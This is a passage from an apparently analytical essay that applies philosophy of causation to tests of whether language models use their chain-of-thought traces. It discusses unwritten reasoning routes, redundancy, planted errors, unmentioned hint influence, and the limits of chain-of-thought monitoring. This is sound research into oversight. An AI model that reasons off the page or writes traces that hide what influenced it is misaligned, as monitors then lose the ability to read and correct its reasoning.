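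Kimi's sufficiency figure adds to the doubt. Its GSM8K traces averaged 5.5 steps, and usually only one or two sentences would state the answer. Yet the model could recover the answer from nine in ten sentences when given each one alone. It could apparently finish most problems from the question and a single line of working, either without writing the rest or by writing new working in its reply. It is hard to see how it could then fail on 98% of them without that line. Kimi's numbers are therefore consistent with overdetermination but don't establish it.

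Unreadable replies could also inflate high scores. If an unreadable reply counts as a changed answer, it raises necessity and lowers sufficiency. On the reviews, o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of only 1.6%, though guessing would have matched the original verdict about half the time. An early version of the study's software misread Claude's answers on news topics and put Claude's necessity at 73%. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the fault, the figure was 3.5%.

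The opposite error is also common. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons of accuracy with and without a trace. Sixteen of them did not prevent the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. Many models do so. Even when told never to show their working, 29 open models gave long answers a third of the time.

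Ariel and colleagues compare this kind of requested answer with a forced one, for which the tester writes the opening of the reply and cuts the model off after at most 16 tokens, or a few words. On competition maths, a trace raised the accuracy of the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. A tester relying on the first figure could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the trace. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings of the request.

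The forced answer is the better baseline for a test of redundancy. The tester should also accept correct answers in the wrong format, as Ariel and colleagues do in one of their two scoring methods, and investigate any result well below chance.

### When the steps carry different evidence

If necessity is low because steps duplicate each other, it should rise when each step contributes something the others lack. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 400 artificial examples that bear on this, 100 for each of four tasks. In the first task, one keyword determines whether a review is positive. In the second, a review contains opposing signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The third combines three independent features, and the fourth is a chain of three or four sums.

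| Necessity by task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Several features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Chain of sums | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

For the first three models, necessity was between 28% and 35% with conflicting cues, well above its level with one cue, as redundancy predicts. When a single word decides the verdict, several steps are likely to repeat it, but a step about the acting can't replace a step about the story. Low necessity on ordinary reviews may therefore be due to the reviews as much as the model.

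The evidence is only suggestive. The verdict on a mixed review is close, so any small disturbance may change it. GPT-OSS had higher necessity on two other tasks than on conflicting cues, and Claude's 7% on chains of sums is hard to explain by repeated evidence, since each sum should depend on the one before. MiniMax's 100% with a single cue may reflect the same formatting trouble as Kimi's replies, since MiniMax also scored 0–1% on real reviews when asked for an immediate verdict.

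### Screening out redundant traces

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, checked, question by question, whether the model needs its trace. They had five open models solve maths problems, then made them answer each problem immediately, five times. They kept a problem only if the answer after the full trace was right and at least four of the five immediate answers were wrong.

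They next removed what they call shortcut steps, which state the answer or are enough on their own to produce it, and discarded any trace that no longer led to the right answer. Finally, they cut each remaining trace to the shortest opening stretch that was still enough to produce the answer, to study one path to it instead of several.

On the MATH-500 problem set, 330 of GPT-OSS-20B's traces qualified, and 235 of these survived the removal of shortcut steps. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 291 qualified and 121 survived. Across all five models and both problem sets, between 33% and 71% survived. Each surviving trace that had contained a shortcut step had at least two written sources for the answer, so redundancy appears to be common even on problems for which the model needs a trace.

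The design avoids overdetermination more than it resolves it. In the multiplication trace, both steps are shortcuts, so Nikankin and colleagues would remove both, find nothing useful left, and discard the trace. Their results therefore show which steps matter once the duplicates are gone.

Removing steps one at a time can still force an arbitrary choice. If two steps are equally good, the procedure drops the one it tries first and has to keep the other. The only verdict Lewis rules out is that the kept step is important and the dropped one is not. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this verdict by leaving steps dropped at this stage unlabelled because, they argue, importance comes in degrees. They are less careful when they suggest that removable steps which look significant are a form of unfaithfulness, because a model can use a step it could have done without.

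Some researchers edit groups of steps, partly because changing a single step often has no measurable effect. The True-Thinking Score, from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), instead tests one step at a time, both with the rest of the trace intact and with the rest disturbed.

### No longer needed, or written in vain

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measure how much of the end of a trace a model can do without. They collected 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on two sets of maths problems. They ran the truncation test on each one, starting with the first step alone. If *N* is the number of steps and *k*\* is the smallest number that gives the right answer, then

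redundancy = 1 − *k*\*/*N*

The multiplication trace has a redundancy of 1 − 1/2, or 50%, because the first calculation is enough. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and problem set. On GSM8K, the model QwQ-32B wrote 23 steps on average and needed 1.2 of them.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish two questions about a step: whether the model still needs it to reach the answer, and whether writing it served no purpose. They measure only the first. Once the first calculation is written, the model no longer needs the check, but the check could have caught a mistake. The model may even have read the final product from the check.

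Truncation also favours early steps because it removes them last. In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues kept only the end of each trace. On MATH-500, a judging model could recover the answer every time from the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace. By this measure, almost everything before the last few steps looks redundant. Both measurements can be right about what is enough, but they don't show that the beginning and the end can be removed together, since the remaining steps might not contain the answer.

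The same caution applies to the single-step deletions by Zhai and colleagues. Deleting a step changed the answer in at most 8.9% of cases for any model and problem set, and in 0 of 698 cases for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable, but this does not mean that a model could lose 90% of them at once. They also stated in the prompt that one step had been removed, which may have encouraged the model to fill the gap.

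A long trace need not be redundant. On one problem about converting numbers between bases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 45 steps, and the answer could not be recovered until all 45 were there. But in six of the eight combinations, the median *k*\* was 1, the smallest value that Zhai and colleagues tested. They never forced an answer with no steps, so these cases may not involve duplicated text. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 141 steps for a problem about seating people around a circular table. The first step only set up the calculation, but it was enough for the right answer. The model must then have done the rest of the calculation without writing it down, and it may not have needed the first step either.

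## When an unwritten route would have taken over

DeepSeek-R1 could finish the seating problem after reading only the first of its 141 steps, but that doesn't show how it reached the answer when it had all 141. With the full trace, it may have taken the result from the text, and it may have calculated the result without writing only when Zhai and colleagues cut the text off. In that case, the full trace preempted an unwritten route that would otherwise have produced the same answer. A researcher can delete a second copy of a step but can't remove an unwritten route by deleting text from the trace.

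### Early and late preemption

In early preemption, something stops the backup process before the main process has finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim, but B sees A pull her trigger and doesn't fire. A's shot kills the dictator. A's taking aim caused the death and B's did not, but the death depends on neither, because either assassin would have killed the dictator without the other.

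In late preemption, the backup keeps going until the main process has brought about the effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Nothing holds Billy's rock back, but it arrives too late and flies through the space where the bottle had been.

Truncation can activate a backup route that was idle. While the trace is intact, the model takes the result from the text instead of calculating it directly. When a researcher removes the trace and asks for an immediate answer, the model has to calculate, and it gives the same answer. The edit triggered the direct calculation, just as B would have fired if A had not taken aim. An inserted mistake can also trigger a repair that the original text did not need.

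Late preemption is also possible. The direct calculation may start whether or not there is a trace, but the written result may settle the answer before the calculation finishes. Finding a direct calculation under way inside the model during the unedited run would therefore not show that it supplied the answer, just as Billy's rock being in the air does not show that he broke the bottle.

### Three structures that edits cannot tell apart

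Let *T* be 1 if the trace contains enough for the answer, *L* be 1 if the unwritten route is able to reach it, and *A* be 1 if the model gives its original answer. The two routes could combine in at least three ways:

| Structure | Equations | What produces the answer when *T* = 1 and *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The trace preempts | *R* = *L* and not *T*; *A* = *T* or *R* | The trace |
| The unwritten route preempts | *Q* = *T* and not *L*; *A* = *L* or *Q* | The unwritten route |
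| Both act | *A* = *T* or *L* | Both together |

Here *R* is 1 if the unwritten route steps in as a backup, and *Q* is 1 if the written route does. These are the results for every setting of *T* and *L*:

| *T* | *L* | *R* | *Q* | *A* if the trace preempts | *A* if the unwritten route preempts | *A* if both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
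| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns are identical, and a line of algebra shows why. If the trace preempts, then

*A* = *T* or (*L* and not *T*) = (*T* or *L*) and (*T* or not *T*) = *T* or *L*

which is the equation for both routes acting. Swapping *T* and *L* gives the same result for the structure in which the unwritten route preempts.

A researcher who sets *T* and *L* and records only *A* will therefore get the same results from all three structures, however many questions the test includes. This would be true even if the researcher could switch off the unwritten route at will, which is impossible by editing a trace. But when both routes are available, the model uses its trace in the first structure, does not use it in the second, and uses it jointly with the unwritten route in the third. Researchers can use formal definitions of actual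 cause to judge each structure, but they first have to find out which one the model has.

Recording the answer's probability helps a little. Suppose truncating the trace lowers it from 99% to 80%. The drop is evidence against the structure in which the unwritten route alone produced the answer, because removing a trace that had no effect should not have changed the probability. That structure could still be correct if the truncated text was strange enough to disturb the unwritten route. The drop doesn't distinguish between the other two structures, because the trace may have produced the answer alone, with a less reliable route as backup, or both routes may have contributed.

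In one setting, *L* = 0 and *T* = 1, all three structures imply that the answer came through the trace. So if a model can answer a question with a trace but not directly, we don't need to know how the routes would have combined. Unfortunately, removing the trace changes the answer on these questions, so the null results come from the other ones.

There is evidence that both routes can act at once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, which found models solving problems by a shortcut while also following the written steps. The two pathways converged in the later layers of the network.

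### Chains of dependence

Lewis's original theory handles the assassins by breaking the killing into stages. It counts *c* as a cause of *e* if a chain of events leads from *c* to *e* and each event depends on the one before it. The bullet's being in mid-air depends on A's taking aim. The death depends on the bullet, because B has already held his fire by the time the bullet is in the air. No such chain leads from B to the death, so only A counts as a cause.

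The same approach can detect reliance on the trace that full truncation misses. Suppose a model can work out the Huhulian percentage directly when it has no trace, but copies the last percentage in the text when a trace is present. With the whole trace removed, it still answers 7.2%. If a researcher cuts the trace from the multiplication onward, leaving the first two sentences, the last percentage is 24%, and the model switches to option B. The answer therefore depends on the later text, which the model would not have written without the opening. By Lewis's definition, the opening helped cause the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer with no trace.

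This only works if the backup is no longer available at the last link. A language model can still use the question or the earlier steps to replace a bad last step when it writes its answer, as if B had kept his gun trained on the dictator after A fired. The answer then doesn't depend on any single stage of the written route, so there is no chain of dependence to find. Garcia's 3B model often followed a wrong answer line, so in many cases no backup took over, but the 32B model almost never followed one.

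The theory fails in cases of late preemption for the same reason. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on that flight, because Billy's rock is right behind hers. So finding a chain of dependence is good evidence of use, but failing to find one is weak evidence against it.

One response is to define the effect more narrowly. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle slightly later, so perhaps that would have been a different shattering, and the actual one depended on Suzy's throw. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because someone who eats dinner before taking poison may die more slowly, which would make the dinner a cause of that particular death. Probability scores create a similar problem, since almost any edit will change the probability of an answer a little. If every change counted as an effect, altering the punctuation would be a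 cause too.

Lewis cautiously preferred another idea, quasi-dependence. If Suzy threw in exactly the same way but Billy were not there, the shattering would depend on her throw. Since the process leading from throw to shattering is the same in both cases, Lewis counted her throw as a cause in both. Testers make a similar inference when they show that a model needs its trace on hard questions and conclude that it uses its trace on easy ones too. That would be reasonable if the model processed the text in the same way each time, but comparing answers cannot establish that it does. A model might depend on every line of a hard calculation and on none of an easy one. Lewis later gave up quasi-dependence, partly because it fails when one order trumps another.

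### When the model corrects a planted mistake

The philosopher Ned Hall devised a case that challenges the idea that a chain of dependence is enough for causation. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. His ducking depended on the boulder, and his walking on depended on his ducking, because otherwise the boulder would have hit him. Lewis's theory therefore implies that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on, which sounds wrong.

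An inserted mistake can have the same role as the boulder. Suppose the model changes the planted 20% in the Huhulian trace back to 24% and gets 7.2%. The correction depended on the mistake, and the right answer depended on the correction, since the model would otherwise have reached 6%. Did the mistake help cause the right answer?

Lewis would say yes. He thought cases like the hiker's mislead us because we mix up what generally happens with what happened this time. Boulders generally stop hikers and mistakes generally spoil answers, but this boulder led to a duck and this mistake led to a correction. His reply is consistent, but testers who use chains to argue that a model used a preempting step must also accept that the model used the planted mistake. Philosophers who reject this verdict can deny that causation always passes along a chain, but then they need another way to handle preemption.

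It's safer for a test report to say that the mistake prompted a correction and that the correction led to the answer. Neither step is much evidence about the original run, where there was nothing to correct.

Sometimes the model ignores the mistake and carries on correctly, as if the boulder had missed the path and the hiker never had to duck. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases. They took traces that had led three small open models to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted the rest and had the model continue writing. An AI judge sorted 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B into three groups:

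- **Silent bypass (45.3%):** the model carries on correctly without mentioning the mistake.
- **Self-correction (26.9%):** the model points out the mistake and recovers.
- **Error propagation (27.8%):** the model follows the mistake to a wrong answer.

Jia and Mu found that the split between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Across four versions of those instructions, the share of bypasses among the continuations without error propagation ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample of 500, but their consensus matched the judge-based labels only 76% of the time. In most of the mismatches, they saw a bypass where the label was self-correction. They always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated. A tester can therefore be fairly confident about whether the mistake reached the answer, but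 much less confident about an automated count of how models avoided it.

### Larger models

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also compared models of different sizes by checking how often a trace changed the answer. On seven of the eight question sets, the trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the trace changed the answer less often as the models got larger and the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models of a certain capability level, "but no higher", seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

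They expected this pattern because a larger model may already be able to predict the answer confidently without a trace. But a larger model could have more backups without using its traces less. Suppose two models take the answer from the trace whenever they have one. Without a trace, the smaller model can answer 50% of the questions and the larger can answer 90%. Removing the traces would change at most 50% of the smaller model's answers and at most 10% of the larger model's. The larger model could look only a fifth as faithful, even though both models used every trace.

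There are good reasons for the opposing reading. The question comes before the trace, so a capable model may compute an easy answer before it writes the first step. It then doesn't need the trace, and training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the model relying on the trace once this no longer improves its answers. This reading seems more likely for a sum of two small numbers. It's less convincing for questions that a model only sometimes gets right directly, where the written result is likely to be more reliable than the direct one. Even if the model computes an answer in advance, it might write that answer into the trace and then copy it to the final line, so the final answer would still depend on the text.

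*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the comparison with open models. In the Llama 2 family, larger models again changed their answers less often, even after the correction for favourite letters. The researchers hypothesise that capable models may store a trace's information in their parameters and use it to predict the answer even when nobody asks them to write it out, which would make it a backup for the written trace. The researchers also dispute that a more accurate model's traces are automatically less faithful.

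One of their results does not fit the backup explanation neatly. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter version depended most on its trace for both two-digit and three-digit addition. Under that explanation, harder problems should leave larger models without a backup, so the model size that depends most on the trace should increase with difficulty. The experiment included only three sizes, so it could easily have missed such an increase.

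### Harder questions

Jia and Mu provide better evidence about difficulty. They counted how often a planted error led to a wrong answer on school maths (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
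| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's usual accuracy on these sets falls from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%, so errors propagate more where it is less accurate. The kinds of error differed between sets, so Jia and Mu also ran matched tests. Changing a number misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on school maths and 64.5% on harder arithmetic problems. Making the number more wrong changed this rate by at most 4 percentage points. Among 29 exam subjects with the same format, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

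The exact slope is less certain. On a random sample of the difficult reasoning tasks, human annotators found propagation in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. They found it in 15% of cases on exam questions and in none on school maths, so the order of the three task types stayed the same.

Jia and Mu describe the trace as load-bearing on hard tasks and decorative on easy ones, where they write that "the model ignores its own reasoning". The same pattern would appear if the model used its original steps in the same way on both but could recover from the edit more often on easy tasks. After the edit, the model has to work out part of the solution again with a false step in front of it. Gemma can nearly always do this on school maths but often cannot on harder arithmetic.

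Gemma's backup on school maths may also be written out. In a silent bypass, the model doesn't mention the mistake, but it may still write the correct calculation. When Ye and colleagues made Gemma answer immediately after a corrupted step, it lost on average more than half of its margin on the same set of problems. The two experiments used different edits and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gemma needs to write more to recover. If so, most of these bypasses are weak evidence of whether it could have answered without a written trace.

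Difficulty alone does not explain how often a model follows planted errors. The DeepSeek model got only 20.2% of the difficult reasoning tasks right, but it followed planted errors on them less often than Gemma or Llama did. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught it to check its own work, though their results for this model come from a smaller and more heavily filtered sample. Apparently, a model can learn to repair errors without being especially good at the task.

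Jia and Mu say that their method measures how tightly the text constrains what comes next. They accept that frequent bypassing is compatible with a trace that accurately reflects the model's computation, but they conclude that a monitor learns nothing from the trace on easy tasks. They may well be right if an unwritten route preempts the trace. But their results also fit the trace preempting the unwritten route, and in that case their conclusion is wrong, because the monitor is reading the text that produced the answer.

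### Backups in newer models

Unwritten routes are becoming more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improve this kind of reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates with better reasoning without a trace, and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its input through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before it writes anything.

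These findings concern what models can do without a trace, and they show that *L* in the equations above is 1 on more questions than it used to be. They don't show how models use the traces they do write, and OpenAI calls unwritten ability an imperfect proxy for how easily people can monitor a model. If researchers keep using the same questions in truncation tests, scores will tend to fall with each generation of models, even if newer models use their traces the same way older ones did.

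Harder questions can partly solve this problem. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can complete without a trace, based on the time people need for it. That length has been doubling about half as fast as an earlier study found for software tasks with written reasoning. The tasks differ, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so there should be plenty of tasks that new models can do only with a trace. A tester has to look for them again with each new model, because it may be able to answer last year's hard questions without one.

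### Training models to follow their traces

Another option is to train the backup away. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, penalise a model during training if its answer survives a corrupted trace. An editing program changes something that should matter, such as a plus sign to a minus sign. A checking program confirms that the original trace was valid and the new one is not. The training then minimises

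loss = task loss − *λ* × *D*(*p*, *p*′)

where *p* is the model's probabilities for the possible answers after the original trace, and *p*′ is its probabilities after the corrupted one. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *λ* controls how much this term counts. The further the answer moves, the lower the loss.

Among school maths problems that a model answered correctly, corrupting the trace changed the answer 22.4% of the time after ordinary training and 85.1% of the time after this training. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The trained models also changed their answers 64–76% of the time after kinds of edit not used in training.

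Akter and colleagues describe a case in which the answer should be 12 and the corrupted trace reads "20+8=12". An ordinary model still answers 12, and the trained model answers 28. They take this as proof that the trained model depends on its trace. But the corrupted line still contains 12, so the ordinary model may have copied its answer from the trace. The line does not contain 28, so the trained model had to do the addition itself. If anything, the example shows the trained model following the plus sign rather than the written result.

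The training also rewards any change of answer, whether or not it follows from the edit. A model could do well by detecting a broken line and switching to another answer. Akter and colleagues made this harder by varying their edits. The results on unfamiliar edits show that the models learned more than a few fixed cues, but they don't rule out that the models learned to change the answer whenever the text looks wrong.

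A more serious worry is that the penalty discourages error correction. A model that notices a false step, repairs it and keeps the right answer gets a higher loss than one that follows the step to a wrong answer. The small drop in accuracy gives little reassurance, because ordinary accuracy tests don't plant mistakes in the reasoning. In practice, as Jia and Mu point out, models encounter wrong steps they did not write, which can come from a faulty software tool, a misleading document, another AI agent's trace or a deliberate attack. A robust backup is desirable in those situations.

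A related problem arises when a trace contains two good derivations and the editor corrupts only one. Keeping the answer is sensible, but the loss still trains the model to change it. Akter and colleagues report that their method does worse than older measures when reasoning paths are redundant, which they found in 4.7–7.3% of cases.

If the training does remove a backup, a later null result is better evidence that the retrained model did not use its trace. We cannot infer from that result what the original model was doing, because the training may have changed a model that ignored its traces into one that follows them.

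Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid penalising corrections. They reward a model for writing traces that are informative about its own output, and report that this makes the trace more relevant to the final answer. Their reward uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This measure is the same in both directions, so a trace written to match an answer the model has already settled on can be just as informative as one that produced the answer. The reward may help a monitor predict what a model will do, but it doesn't by itself favour traces that the model uses to reach its answer.

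## Choosing what the reasoning is compared with

Deleting a reasoning step, inserting a mistake into it, and replacing it with dots can give three different results on the same trace. All three can be right, because each edit compares the step with a different alternative, and the step may matter relative to one but not another.

The philosophers Cei Maslen, Jonathan Schaffer and Robert Northcott have all defended contrastive theories of causation, which build such alternatives, or contrasts, into causal claims. In Schaffer's version, a full claim has four parts:

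*c* rather than *c*\* caused *e* rather than *e*\*

In the simplest case, this is true if *c* and *e* happened, and *e*\* would have happened if *c*\* had happened instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop without the cake, but would have been just as ill if she had bought it. So stealing the cake rather than leaving without it caused her to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

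A sentence can leave out a comparison that its meaning depends on, as "Ann prefers chocolate" does. The same may be true of "the short circuit caused the fire," which critics of contrasts cite because it names no alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Christopher Hitchcock with a stronger argument for contrasts, which concerns a moderate smoker who develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking promotes cancer compared with not smoking, and prevents it compared with heavy smoking. In the same way, a trace with one small error may help a model compared with no trace and harm it compared with a correct one.

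### One step and four alternatives

The third sentence of the Huhulian trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2%, which is option D. A hypothetical model copies a result from the text if there is one, and calculates it internally if the text stops before giving one. Dots disrupt this model, as lists of animals disrupted Qwen3-235B, and the hypothetical model then picks the last percentage it read. A researcher removes the fourth sentence, which names the option, from every version of the trace and tries four edits to the third sentence.

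| The third sentence rather than... | Model's answer | Did that difference cause the model to pick D rather than something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D (7.2%) | No |
| "Multiplying the two shares gives 7.2%" | D (7.2%) | No |
| "0.24 × 0.3 = 15.6%" | E (15.6%) | Yes |
| A row of dots | B (24%) | Yes |

These are four separate causal claims about one sentence, and a different model could give a different pattern of answers. Rewording the sentence is like paying for the cake, since the text still contains the same result. If rewording has no effect, we learn about the role of the wording but not about the role of the result. The "yes" in the last row may be due as much to the harm done by the dots as to the loss of the sentence.

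Deletion is a less basic test than it may seem, because it is hard to define what would happen without a step. Lewis's *Causation As Influence* observes that the smallest change that would stop an event from occurring is to replace it with a nearly identical one, which would probably have nearly the same effects. Lewis had therefore asked readers to imagine the event cut cleanly out of history. A researcher can cut a sentence cleanly out of a trace, but the model then has to answer from an incomplete text, and in the imagined model this triggers the unwritten calculation.

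### What counts as a different outcome

The effect needs a contrast too. Suppose the imagined model is replaced by one that weighs the text less predictably and gave D a probability of 97% before the edit. A researcher changes the result to 15.6%, so a model that follows the text should now pick E. Here are three possible outcomes:

| Probabilities after the edit | Different answer? | Predicted answer? | Lower probability for D? |
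|---|---|---|---|
| D 58%, E 38% | No | No | Yes |
| B 60%, D 30%, E 5% | Yes | No | Yes |
| E 85%, D 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A switch to E is the best evidence that the model read the result and relied on it. A switch to B could mean that the false equation merely disturbed the model. Researchers can't predict a particular answer when they delete text or replace it with dots, so those tests can't provide this kind of evidence. The same logic applies when researchers try to steer a model to a predicted answer by changing its internal activity.

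A fall in the probability of D is the easiest of the three to find and the least informative. In the first row, though, the rise in E suggests that the text had a specific effect on the model, which a score based only on D would not show.

Contrasts also limit what a tester can conclude from a chain of causes. Suppose someone puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts did not cause the ignition. Maslen explains that the salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, while the ignition depended on there being a flame rather than none. The two claims use different contrasts, so they can't be chained together. Similarly, a tester might find that rewording step one changes the phrasing of step two, and that deleting step two changes the answer. It doesn't follow that the wording of step one affected the answer.

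### When two tests disagree about the same traces

To compare the hint-based test with others, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring an answer that was wrong, or at least different from the model's first choice. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the hinted answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to that answer.

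For every combination of model, question set and type of hint, at least 80% of traces failed the hint-based test because they did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each failed trace with three dots, left the hint in the prompt and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of these traces, reaching 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint. Under the usual reading of this edit, the traces whose answers changed were faithful.

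The two tests compare different things:

- **Hint-based test:** the hint rather than no hint caused the hinted answer rather than the original one. The researcher then checks separately whether the trace mentions the hint.
- **Dots test:** the trace rather than dots caused the hinted answer rather than some other answer.

Both causal claims can be true of the same trace. The hint may have changed what the model wrote, and the changed text may then have led to the hinted answer. Such a trace doesn't fully report what influenced the model, but the model still used the trace to reach its answer.

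In a third test, Zaman and Srivastava trained a model to forget a reasoning step and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a trace. A trace was eligible only if the model gave the same answer without it. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed. A dots test is likely to give a null result on eligible traces, so some disagreement between the two tests is expected. Gemma-3-4B did better on the dots test and worse on the forgetting test, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single metric fully captures faithfulness.

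They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the trace. Let *p*(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer, let "plain" mean without the hint, and let the "hinted trace" be the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Averaged over the questions,

direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, plain trace) − *p*(plain prompt, plain trace)

indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, hinted trace) − *p*(plain prompt, plain trace)

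With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which states the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares.

This comparison can detect an effect that the dots test misses. Suppose the hint and the hinted trace are each enough to produce the hinted answer. Replacing the trace with dots leaves the hint in place, so the answer stays the same. In the formula for the indirect effect, the hint is absent from both terms, and the result is 1 − 0 = 1. This shows that the trace can produce the answer without the hint, but not which of them produced it when both were present.

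Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint, but it was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Graded edits and graded outcomes

A tester can compare the reasoning with several alternatives instead of just one. In 2000 Lewis replaced his original theory with one based on influence. An event *c* influences an event *e* if a substantial range of small changes to *c* would have led to a range of different versions of *e*. The changes can be in whether, when or how *c* happens, and they may affect when and how *e* happens, not only whether it does. On this theory, *c* causes *e* if a chain of one or more steps of influence connects them.

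Lewis developed this theory partly to deal with what philosophers call trumping, as in the case of the major and the sergeant who both order an advance. The soldiers would still have advanced if either officer had stayed silent. But if the major had shouted "Take cover!" or "Retreat!" instead, they would have done that, whereas changing the sergeant's order in the same ways would have made almost no difference. Therefore the major's order, not the sergeant's, caused the advance.

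*Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011) argues that there is little reason to treat trumping as a kind of preemption. Contrasts make this easier to see. The major's order to advance rather than retreat caused the soldiers to advance rather than retreat, which is ordinary dependence. The puzzle arises only if we compare his order with his giving no order.

A tester can turn Lewis's theory into a procedure:

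1. Choose a figure in the trace and write a range of alternatives, from one wrong digit to a number ten times too large. Add a harmless rewording as a control.
2. For each version, have the model answer several times in its own words. Record whether it keeps its original answer, how the answer differs, and how much it writes before answering.
3. Restore the figure and do the same with any other step that could have supplied the answer.
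4. Compare how closely the answer follows each step, and how much it moves under the control.

Here is how this would work on the trace that calculates 4,817 × 263 twice, for a model that always copies the last result:

| First calculation | Check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,266,871 | 1,266,871 | 1,266,871 |
| 1,266,881 | 1,266,871 | 1,266,871 |
| 1,366,871 | 1,266,871 | 1,266,871 |
| 1,266,871 | 1,266,881 | 1,266,881 |
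| 1,266,871 | 1,366,871 | 1,366,871 |

The check plays the major's role. Multiple-choice questions would hide some of this pattern, because several wrong numbers can lead to the same option. Lewis calls this many-to-one relation funnelling.

The most common objection to the theory is that it counts too many causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced when the fire happened, but most people would say that it caused the delay, not the fire. Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, notes that Peter Menzies calls this "the problem of profligate causation". Lewis replies that we can ignore negligible influences, just as we can call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. The control in the procedure gives a tester some idea of which influences are negligible. If rewording a step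 moves the probability of the answer by 3 points, and a wrong digit moves it by 4, the wrong digit's effect is poor evidence that the model uses the step.

Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, presents a more damaging case. Pam presses a button that electrocutes Vic. Bob watches from a room full of switches and dials that could change the shock in many ways, but he touches nothing. Pam caused the electrocution and Bob's watching did not, yet small changes in what Bob did would have altered it far more than small changes in how Pam pressed the button. Schaffer concludes that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Noordhof (2001) finds flaws in Schaffer's discussion but develops one of the cases into his own challenge.

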